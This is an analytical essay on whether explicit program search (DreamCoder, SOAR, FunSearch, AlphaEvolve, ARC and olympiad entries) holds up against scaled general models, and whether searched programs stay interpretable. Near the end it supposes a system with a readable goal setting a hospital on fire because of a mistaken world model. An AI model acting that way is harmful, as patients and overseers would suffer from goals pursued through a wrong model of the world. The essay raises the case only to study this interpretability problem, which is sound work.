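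After six cycles on list-processing tasks, DreamCoder could sort a list with a program of five calls, which took the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. It had already learned to filter a list, then to find the maximum, and then to find the nth largest element. The same program written in the original operators has 32 calls. DreamCoder found its program in less than ten minutes, while Ellis and colleagues calculate that blind search would need more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version.

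They tested the system in eight domains, including drawing, planning towers of toy blocks, editing text and finding formulas in physics. On a set of text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the longer time and extra processors that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, while the competition's best program solved 82.4%. It used a single library for all the problems, although the competition supplied a separate hand-built library for each.

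DreamCoder needed both its learned library and its network to get its best results. Ellis and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one or the other, and with a blind search that ran for 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all the new tasks, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%.

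This is good evidence that a program search can turn compute into better operators, but only on a small scale. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 ordinary processors, and the researchers usually supplied only 100 to 200 tasks. They also chose the starting operators and built domain knowledge into the network, such as convolution for images. In one experiment they gave the system much less help, starting it with recursion and a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved 20 introductory programming exercises and reinvented many of the standard tools for processing lists. So DreamCoder could replace some hand-built structure with compute, but it needed a lot of compute to solve exercises that a beginner could do.

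Much of the difficulty was in the abstraction phase, because a program has an enormous number of equivalent forms. One pair of simple list programs had about 10¹⁴. DreamCoder stored these forms compactly but still handled longer programs poorly. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson et al., 2022) introduced a tool called Stitch that avoids most of this work. Suppose three solved programs contain the expressions `3 + (2 + 4) × 2`, `3 + 4 × (3 + x)` and `3 + x × (2 + 1)`. Stitch starts with an incomplete pattern such as `3 + ?` and fills in the gap in steps until it reaches `3 + a × b`, which fits all three. Because filling in a gap can never make a pattern fit more places, Stitch can calculate the most that any completion of the pattern could shorten the programs, and abandon the pattern if it has already found a better one.

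Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries of similar quality. If the price of compute fell a hundredfold per decade, cheaper hardware alone would take 15 to 20 years to give the same speed-up. But Stitch speeds up only the step that builds a library from programs already found, so finding those programs takes as long as before.

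Systems based on language models seem to benefit less from libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examines TroVE, which collects Python functions while solving problems, and LEGO-Prover, which collects proven mathematical lemmas. Neither directly reused what it had collected. The paper's experiments suggest that indirect reuse, such as imitating a stored function without calling it, can't fully explain the systems' gains either. The systems' developers had measured accuracy without checking whether the libraries were used, and the versions they built for comparison removed other parts along with the library, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

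One plausible reason is that a strong guide needs little search to find long programs. A model that has read millions of Python functions can often write ten familiar lines correctly on the first attempt, so it gains little from a stored operator that replaces them. If so, stronger guides will give developers less reason to build a shared vocabulary of operators, which was one of the more promising sources of short programs.

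### Training the guide

A model that can write whole programs might also be able to give the answer directly. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ARC-like puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that transforms the input grid, and the other learned to produce the output grid directly. On 400 public ARC tasks, the program-writing model solved 18.8% with 2,048 programs per task, and the direct model solved 15.3%.

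Each copy of the network failed most of the tasks that the other solved. This pattern held when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, so it was not just chance. The copy that wrote programs was better at counting and at combining several rules, while the copy that predicted answers directly was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is wider than it is tall. Writing explicit code therefore gave the network abilities that it lacked when it was trained on the same puzzles to answer directly.

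To train both models, people wrote 100 sample programs, each with a description and a way of generating new grids. A language model then recombined these into 100,000 or more new puzzles. Adding more human-written samples soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from them kept helping, as did testing more programs on each task. A defender of program synthesis would hope for this result, since people did a modest amount of work once and compute then improved on it. But the results also depended on which language model wrote the puzzle descriptions. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of the smaller GPT-4o mini, the program-writing model improved from 11.1% to 18.8%, and the direct model only from 13.5% to 15.3%.

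The program writer also needed a great deal of search. With more training puzzles and 20,000 programs per task, it solved 38% of tasks. A lower-compute version that could run on the contest's hardware tested only a few hundred programs and solved 14%, while a low-compute version of the direct model solved 32%. About 9% of the programs that fitted a task's examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid, though a majority vote among the programs would remove about half of these errors.

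The best system first looked for a program and used the direct model if it found none. It solved 56.75% of the tasks, close to the average person's 60.2%. An engineer could inspect the program behind some of its answers, but the rest came directly from a neural network.

Li and colleagues concluded that a cleverer neural program search was unlikely to be fruitful, and that the field needed a new representation that mixed symbolic and neural parts. A system called SOAR soon gave some reason to doubt this. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes how SOAR uses the results of its search to train the language model that guides it. For each task, the model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones, each time seeing what the program got wrong. The researchers then train the model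 on a selection of these attempts, and the improved model starts the next round.

Correct programs are rare at first, so SOAR also trains on incorrect ones. A program that mirrors a grid when it should have rotated it is still a correct solution to a mirroring puzzle. SOAR replaces the intended outputs with the program's actual outputs, which turns the failure into a valid training example.

The table gives the share of 400 public ARC test tasks that each model solved.

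| Model | Parameters | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 repairs | Same search after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 32 billion | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

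Without training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per task, and increasing model size beyond 32 billion parameters hardly helped. Training raised this ceiling, including when total compute was held constant. After training, the smallest model scored ten points higher than the largest model had before training. When all five trained models voted on the answers, they solved 52% of the tasks.

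Pourcel and colleagues call this self-improvement, but that is only partly right for the smaller models, because the final versions learned from programs that all five models had found over several rounds. The smallest model reached 19.9% when trained only on programs from its own search and 33.0% when trained on the pooled programs. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 34.6% and 39.8%. The comparison isn't exact because the pooled programs also came from more rounds, but the small model clearly learned a lot from the larger ones.

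The final scores also include two rounds of training on the test puzzles, without their answers, which added a few points. The puzzles had been public since 2019, so the language models may have seen solutions to some of them before the experiment. The gains shrank from round to round as SOAR's programs for each solved task became more alike. Training the guide raised the limit on scores several times, but the experiment doesn't show that this can continue indefinitely.

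SOAR uses its extra compute to search for programs, and trains the model that guides the search on data the search produces. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in much the same way. Its tree search found better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network then learned from them. SOAR is a better argument that program synthesis can scale than Greenblatt's straight line, because the benefit of each round of search carries over to later tasks.

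### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's program-search systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have produced new mathematical results without retraining their language models. Both work on problems where a computer can score any proposed solution.

In FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, people write the evaluator and most of the program, and a language model rewrites one important function. FunSearch gives the model earlier versions in order of score, and the model writes a new one. FunSearch then runs the new version and stores it with its score, so that good versions can be used as examples in later prompts. To preserve variety, it keeps several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the weakest populations with copies of good programs from the others.

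FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, collections of points on a grid in which no three lie on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, where each coordinate can take three values, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. A run typically needed around a million programs, and only a few runs found the 512-point set. The developers reported that the choice of language model made little difference as long as the model had trained on enough code, so nearly all the extra compute went into the search.

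AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, rewrites entire files of code and uses DeepMind's more capable Gemini models. According to its developers, it needs to generate only thousands of programs, compared with millions for FunSearch, and unlike FunSearch it benefits from stronger language models. It can also run evaluations that take hours on specialized chips. Much of the compute has therefore moved from generating candidate programs to training the language model and testing each candidate more thoroughly.

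DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The previous best method, applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. DeepMind chose the problems, so we can't infer from these results how well the system would do on mathematics in general.

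The developers also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested the resulting versions on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in higher dimensions. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes. Another version used only a small language model, and a third left background information about the problem out of its prompts. All three did worse than the full system with the same compute budget.

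Evolution and a strong guide were therefore both useful, which supports describing such systems as hybrids. But the tests covered only two kinds of problem and one generation of models. They don't show whether evolution will matter as much when the guide is much better, and the earlier arithmetic suggests it will matter less on problems of fixed difficulty.

Pourcel and colleagues suggest that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could also learn from their own searches, as SOAR does. In January 2026, a group including researchers from Stanford and Nvidia released TTT-Discover, which applies a similar idea by continuing to train an open language model while the model works on a single problem. The group reports slightly better results than AlphaEvolve's on some of the same mathematical problems.

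### From hand-made languages to Python

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by a blind search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Later entrants improved the operations, and one of their programs reached 40%. By the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues still didn't think searches guided by neural networks had decisively beaten blind search, and both approaches scored in the 40% range.

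Hand-made languages seem to do better with little compute but fall behind with more, as the bitter lesson predicts. Contest entries could use only about $10 of compute. Under that limit, the best hand-made language scored 40% on the hidden tasks, and Li and colleagues' Python writer scored 4%. With a much larger budget, SOAR's combined models solved 52% of the public test tasks, compared with 39% for the 2020 winner's program, whose author had looked at those tasks while designing it. The two comparisons use different puzzles and very different systems, so they can't show exactly how much compute it takes for the hand-made language to fall behind.

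Comparing SOAR with CodeIt, a 2024 system, comes closer to isolating the effect of the language. Like SOAR, CodeIt learned from its failed programs by treating them as solutions to other puzzles, but it wrote them in a hand-made language, and it scored 15%. SOAR adapted this method to Python and did much better. But SOAR also used larger models and could repair its programs, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to Python.

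Li and colleagues think a hand-made language has an error floor because its designers inevitably leave out operations that some tasks require. They recommend giving the search a library of useful operations within a general language, so that it can still build any others a task requires. Their own library includes functions for finding objects and detecting symmetries. This human knowledge speeds up the search without ruling out any solutions.

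In one sense, the move to Python confirms the bitter lesson within program synthesis. Researchers gave up operators they had designed by hand, and systems that relied more on learning and search overtook the older ones once they had enough compute. But the new systems still search for explicit programs, so this is evidence against hand-made languages, not against programs in general. A defender of explicit programs can reasonably say that the field has learned from Sutton and changed its methods.

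Large language models made it practical to search for ARC solutions written in Python. A blind search would be hopeless, because Python allows so many more programs than a few dozen grid operations do. The models could guide the search because they had been trained on an enormous amount of human-written code. AlphaCode, for example, did poorly without such training. People did not write that code to help solve ARC puzzles, and nobody had to work out which parts of it would be useful. In this respect, the code is more like the text that language models learn from than like the rules of an expert system.

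These experiments therefore weaken the objection's third premise, that program-based systems depend on structure supplied by people. The 2020 ARC winner depended on a language designed for the puzzles. Li and colleagues' largest system depended on 160 sample programs and a small library, and SOAR depended on none of these. But each later system relied more on a trained network to find its programs than the one before, and the programs were no longer limited to a small set of operators that a person had chosen and understood.

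## Public contests: abstract puzzles and olympiad mathematics

On ARC, systems that write Python have overtaken those that use hand-made languages, but both search for explicit programs. Public contests are also open to systems that never write a program. Results from ARC and olympiad mathematics are useful for testing the objection, because explicit methods led at first in both and general models later caught up.

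### What people predicted

When Chollet released ARC in 2019, he suggested that a program search guided by deep learning could solve it. The winners of the first contest, in 2020, all used program synthesis, and Chollet recalled four years later that he had predicted this. The best entry scored about 20%, and Chollet and colleagues report that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. But the 2020 winner searched blindly, without the deep-learning guidance Chollet had suggested.

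Knoop and Chollet made bolder claims in October 2024. They said that deep learning was not enough to beat ARC. Knoop predicted that the solution would come from an outsider, not "a commercial lab training massive models", and guessed that a model with seven billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could do it. Chollet argued that language models fail on even slightly unfamiliar problems, and that all of deep learning shares this limitation. He expected guided program search to solve the benchmark within a few years.

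Many researchers also doubted that scale would be enough. In a survey of 475 people by AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents were academics, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that were doing the scaling. The question was also vague. OpenAI had recently introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and respondents could have counted these as either more scaling or a new idea.

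### The scores

ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the benchmark, keeps the grid puzzles but requires solvers to combine concepts in new ways. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

| Date | Version | System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | Blind search with hand-written operations | 20% |
| November 2024 | 1 | Contest winner, the ARChitects | Network retrained on each puzzle | 53.5% |
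| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3 | Reasoning model | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| July 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning model | 97.5% |
| Early 2025 | 2 | OpenAI's o3 | Reasoning model | 1–2% |
| November 2025 | 2 | Contest winner, NVARC | Networks retrained on each puzzle | 24.0% |
| January 2026 | 2 | Johan Land's system | Several methods built around commercial models | 72.9% |
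| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Reasoning model | 84.6% |
| Mid-2026 | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning model | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning model | 95.0% (OpenAI's figure) |
| March 2026 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Reasoning model | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning model | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning model | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software |

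The winning contest entries ran on limited hardware and were tested on puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize had seen. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate set of puzzles, which has passed through the companies' servers and may have leaked. The results of the 2026 contest are due on December 4, according to ARC Prize.

### How long hand-built search led

On the first version of ARC, hand-built search led for about four years. The best score rose only from 20% to 33% between 2020 and early 2024, and Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to better hand-made languages. They say every top approach relied on program search until 2024, but they also credit the 33%, reached at the end of 2023, to MindsAI, a team that was already training a neural network on each puzzle. Networks may therefore have caught up a little earlier than is usually said.

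MindsAI uses test-time training. Before answering, the system adjusts a language model's weights using the puzzle's example pairs, usually with altered copies, and the adjusted model then predicts the output grid directly. In the 2024 contest MindsAI reached 55.5% but kept its code private, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who used the same method. The best system built on a hand-made language scored 40%.

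This is the fairest comparison between the two approaches, because every entry had the same 100 hidden puzzles and up to 12 hours on the same graphics chip. The limit covered only the contest run, though, so it didn't count the compute used to train the eight-billion-parameter language model that the ARChitects started from.

Large networks alone did not beat hand-built search. Chollet and colleagues report that no network that predicted grids directly scored above 11% unless it also trained on the puzzle it was solving. When ARC Prize gave the puzzles to commercial models in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, still below the 2020 program. All the 2020 entries combined could reach 49%.

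OpenAI's o3 passed all of these scores in December 2024, less than two months after Knoop had predicted that an outsider would win. The higher of its two scores also exceeded the 85% required for the grand prize, but o3 could not have won, because entries had to run offline on a small budget and winners had to publish their code. The prize was still unclaimed at the end of 2025, so Knoop's prediction about who would win it had not been proved wrong, although he was wrong about who would first reach the target score.

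When o3's results came out, Chollet said that the model might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute. He was right, and The Decoder later put its score at 1–2%. General models reached 84.6% about a year after that.

Knoop's guess about small models has also held up fairly well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public test puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network. They had meant it to guide an evolutionary search by supplying candidates, but the search worked less well than they had hoped, and the network turned out to be the better solver. A single model of this design solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

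CompressARC, an even smaller network with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, matching the 2020 winner's score without any program search (ARC Prize, 2025). It trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for a short description of that puzzle, as Chollet's Symbolic Descent is supposed to, but by gradient descent on its weights. A preference for short explanations can therefore help a system without producing anything a person could read.

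### Chollet's account of o3

Chollet saw o3 as an example of the program search he had recommended all along, not as a defeat for it. In a passage reproduced on Willison's weblog, in *10 posts tagged “francois-chollet”*, Chollet suggests that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps as AlphaZero searches through moves, with another model judging which are promising. Each chain of thought describes the steps needed to solve the puzzle, so he calls it a program written in natural language. On this account, o3 is "a form of deep learning-guided program search".

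Chollet said he was speculating, since OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. The scores do show that extra computation at answer time helped. With 172 times the compute, the error rate fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The gain was only 1.6 percentage points per doubling of compute, a slower rate than Greenblatt's program search would have needed to reach 85%. But o3 started from a much higher score, and the last puzzles are presumably the hardest. The cheaper setting cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Willison estimates that the expensive setting would have cost about $1.1 million at the same price per unit of compute.

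The curve does not show what the extra compute was doing. A model that thinks for longer might compare whole solutions, correct one solution repeatedly, or take more steps. All of these are search in Sutton's broad sense, so o3 fits the bitter lesson easily. It is much weaker evidence for program synthesis, because whether it counts as program search depends on how loosely one uses the word "program".

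Chollet pointed out that a computer can run a symbolic program directly, but a natural-language program needs a language model to carry it out. He concluded that natural-language programs can't be tested by running them directly and depend on another model's judgment, which may go wrong on unfamiliar problems.

This is slightly too strong for ARC. ARC Prize describes a system by Jeremy Berman that evolves written instructions until they give the right answers on all of a puzzle's examples, so English instructions can be tested in the same way as a Python program. But a network still has to interpret them, and its interpretation may change with the input. Suppose the rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow. A Python program has to settle whether an outline with a diagonal gap counts as closed, and an engineer can read the code to see how, whereas the English sentence leaves that decision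 to the network.

That matters more for safety than for the score. Russell's safety case depends on code with a defined meaning, which an English instruction lacks. To prove anything about the instruction's effects, an engineer would have to prove something about the network that follows it.

A long chain of thought is also a strange kind of program, because it resembles the log of a search more than the program that the search would return. ARC Prize reports that on one ARC puzzle Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, or short pieces of text, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The rule for solving the puzzle can't be that long, so most of Deep Think's text must be exploration and checking.

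If Chollet's account is right, search did well and explicit programs did not. A defender of program synthesis can cite o3 as evidence that guided search scales, but can't also claim that the resulting systems have the safety of explicit code.

### Hand-built additions to general models

On later versions of ARC, people mostly put their own ideas into software built around a commercial model. The company Poetiq wrote a system that has a model propose, check and revise solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize found that this system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Johan Land's more elaborate system reached 72.9% the following month, but Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it in February 2026. These systems had led on ARC-AGI-2 for about two months, compared with about four years for hand-built search on the first benchmark.

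The additions did help, and the model's developers may have learned from them. ARC Prize had predicted that general improvements of this kind would eventually move into the commercial systems. In that case, human ideas would speed up a general method without remaining a separate, readable part of it.

ARC-AGI-3 shows more clearly where hand-built structure fails. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help Claude Opus 4.6 play the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude with this software scored 97.1% on a game the software was designed for, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a tiny sample, but the objection's second premise predicts this kind of failure when human knowledge fits one domain too closely.

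Tufa Labs, which led the 2026 contest at the halfway stage, reached a similar conclusion. In its entry, a fairly small language model plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse and that it did better when it improvised. They credited their gains to better base models and to showing the model pictures of the board. The third-placed team had built machinery to generate and compare several possible actions, but its best run had all of it turned off.

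Tufa's model still wrote explicit code, which helped it explore and keep track of a game. But as with other coding agents, its safety would depend on the network that generated the code.

GPT-6 Astra went further and devised its own notation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and used a shorthand similar to a domain-specific language to track the game and plan moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 did something similar on a smaller scale, translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections.

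These observations support Chollet's view that symbolic models are useful for unfamiliar problems. They also suggest that people need not build in the symbols, because a large enough network can invent them when they help. This supports the reply to the bitter lesson, since it weakens the premise that symbolic systems depend on structure supplied by people. It does less for the safety case, because Astra's rules are notes that a network writes for its own use, and nothing forces the network's next action to follow from them.

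Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software, which let it carry forward only the notes it kept. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a version that preserved its earlier reasoning in a form ARC Prize describes as opaque, and that condensed long histories. The gap shows that the notes left out much of what Astra could use. It does not measure how much performance is lost by requiring readable reasoning, because the two settings also differed in other ways.

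### Budgets, settings and training material

The systems had very different budgets. Contest entries for ARC-AGI-2 could spend $50 on 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, and Poetiq's system would have cost about $3,700 for the same number. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winner's cost as $0.20 per puzzle. The winner's 24% and Deep Think's 84.6% are therefore weak evidence of which method would win with equal budgets. Nobody has spent a large laboratory's budget on an explicit program search for these puzzles.

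Test settings can change a score almost as much as a new model can. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then obtained 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold gain, so it presumably started from a score other than the official one. Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to every customer and not designed for ARC, but he ruled out software containing knowledge of the benchmark.

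Training material is harder to control, because companies rarely disclose it. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's color codes correctly (3 means green, for example), although the test instructions never mentioned ARC or colors. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the format inflated later scores too. Opus 5 improved on the previous model by far less on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that it did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. That would fit training on similar games, although Ning's test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

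The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes blind search. On each level, a player that needs ten times as many actions as a good human player scores 1% rather than 10%. A system that learned by trying moves at random would therefore score badly even if it eventually solved every game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can search as much as it likes in its own reasoning without lowering its score.

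All of this makes the size of the general models' lead uncertain. It casts less doubt on the 2024 contest, where learned networks beat the best hand-made language on hidden puzzles with equal hardware. ARC Prize also warns that its newest games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and that caution applies equally to program search.

### Olympiad mathematics

ARC puzzles have exact answers but no standard language for expressing solutions, whereas mathematics has languages such as Lean, in which people or machines write theorems and proofs as code. A checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Searching for a Lean proof is therefore a kind of program synthesis with an almost perfect evaluator, which ought to suit explicit methods very well.

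Systems that combined neural networks with explicit programs led at first in olympiad mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. Google DeepMind tested two systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, with a neural network proposing steps, and learned from the proofs it found much as AlphaZero learned from its games. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with an explicit program that worked out the consequences. Together they scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

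People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Even so, AlphaProof was close to what a defender of program synthesis would want, because a neural network guided the search but the result was an explicit proof whose validity did not depend on the network.

The lead lasted about a year. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, enough for a gold medal, using models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Formal provers were not far behind. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four during the contest period and a fifth afterwards. On ARC, by contrast, hand-made languages were well behind by the time general models took the lead.

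Aristotle combines the two approaches. It drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller claims, and searches for formal proofs of those claims. The ordinary-language draft helps with discovery, and Lean constrains the search and rejects mistakes.

In 2026 companies claimed full marks on the olympiad. If those claims are right, the contest can no longer show whether formal or informal methods are better, since a perfect score leaves no room to improve. The contest is also a weak test of the general claim about readable AI, because olympiad problems have short statements and known solutions, and decades of earlier problems are available for training.

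Research mathematics is a harder test. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long, and allowed each system 24 hours without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model and more computation on each problem, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the openly available model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer. The last two systems cost about the same, but the one with the stronger base model did far better. Their software also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, but it fits the earlier finding that the quality of a search depends on what guides it.

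Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the First Proof answers. They judged exposition and citations as well as correctness, and found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Reviewing proofs this way would be hard to sustain if AI systems produced hundreds of them.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Many came with machine-checked Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. These formal proofs are valuable mainly because they let people trust results they have no time to read. Lean had a different role in AlphaProof, which had to search in Lean to find a proof at all.

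The change is real but easy to overstate. A finished Lean proof looks the same whether a system discovered it in Lean or translated it from an argument in English, so the manuscripts can't be used to determine how the model found its results. Formal checking may also help with discovery during training. According to Knoop and Chollet, OpenAI's o1 learned partly from chains of reasoning, in fields such as code and mathematics, that formal methods had scored. If later models learned in the same way, some of their skill at writing proofs in English may come from formal checking.

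The olympiad record weakens the case for making a system reason in formal language to make it capable, but not the case for requiring its answers in that language. Mathematicians can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that found it, provided the formal statement matches what they meant, so they lose little if the model searches for the proof in weights they can't read.

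## Whether programs found by search can be understood and checked

The objection's first premise is that a program-based system is safe because people can understand and check its structure. People can usually do both with a hand-written program, because the programmer chose each part for a reason and can explain it. A program found by search may pass every check without anyone being able to explain why it works. If most of the structure that remains competitive as compute grows can be checked but not explained, a defender of program-based AI has to say how much of the safety case depends on people understanding the program.

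### Where the complexity comes from

Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex implies that neural networks are hard to understand mainly because the world they model is complex. Any system that predicts text well has to store, in some form, what people have written about chess openings, tax law and penguins. On this view, moving that content from weights into code would leave it just as hard to understand.

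Translating a neural network into code isn't enough to make it understandable or checkable. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Any such network is equivalent to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The tree is as explicit as a program can be, but for a large network it could have more branches than any computer could store.

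Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that people overrate the legibility of logical and probabilistic models because their variables are labeled with familiar words. His example is a small model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet a sidewalk and make it slippery. If someone replaced the labels with random strings, the model would make exactly the same inferences, but a reader would have no idea what it was about. In Wentworth's view, interpreting a system means finding out what each part corresponds to in the world, and naming a variable "tree" is no evidence that it tracks trees.

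In Russell's example of dishonest website users, an analyst can find the bad assumption because a person wrote the word "honest" next to it. A search that invented the same variable would not have named it. DreamCoder's operator for finding the nth largest element of a list had no name either, until the researchers worked out what it did. A later system called LILO uses a language model to write names and descriptions for such operators. That makes them easier to use, although a plausible but wrong name could mislead a reader more than no name.

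One respondent to Wentworth accepts the point about labels but considers the title too strong, because the number of parts also matters. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but nobody can understand a program with a trillion or a network with a quadrillion. The respondent expects a probabilistic program with general intelligence to have billions of unlabeled parts, and so disagrees with Wentworth more about today's models than about future ones.

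In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) expects the same outcome even for a system that begins as a short, elegant program. He cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. A short learning program can reach that level only by growing as it learns. Language models already do this, since fairly simple training code produces complex models.

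Wyeth, who describes his post as speculation with some mathematical support, adds that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. This is a problem for methods that look for the shortest model, such as Chollet's Symbolic Descent. On small tasks, the shortest program is often also the clearest. But readable code contains names, comments and intermediate steps that a computer doesn't need, and a search that rewards only shortness would remove them.

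Legg's theorem sets a minimum on how much a system must contain, but it doesn't limit how well the contents can be organized. An encyclopedia is long, but a reader can check one entry without reading the others. Game engines and epidemic simulators are too large for any one person to know completely, yet an engineer can find the part that sets gravity or the infection rate and change it. But people organized those programs on purpose, and a search will produce programs organized this way only if the language or the scoring rewards it.

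### A readable goal in an opaque system

It might be enough to know which part of a program does what. A system that plans ahead can keep its model of the world in one data structure and its goals in another, whereas a language model mixes both in the same weights. Even if both structures are opaque, an engineer knows which one contains the goals and can test or replace it separately. A very capable system will know things that people don't, so they won't be able to follow all of its world model, but its goals could still be simple.

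A goal has to refer to parts of the system's world model. If the goal is to keep patients healthy, someone has to connect "patient" and "healthy" to the right parts. When those parts are learned, someone has to find out what they correspond to, which is Wentworth's problem. A match that works in ordinary cases may fail in unusual ones, and a system that pursues its goal very effectively is likely to create unusual cases. A strange world model can also make a harmless goal produce strange behavior. For example, if the model wrongly implies that the world is a simulation whose operators will heal all patients if the hospital burns down, the system would have a reason to start the fire even though its goal is perfectly readable.

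Wyeth concludes that safety has to be designed in, and that the system must optimize something that is safe to optimize. He doubts that a short algorithm makes this easier to establish. Predicting the next word is a simple training objective, but it doesn't determine what the trained language model will pursue, and he suspects that other simple learning algorithms would have the same problem.

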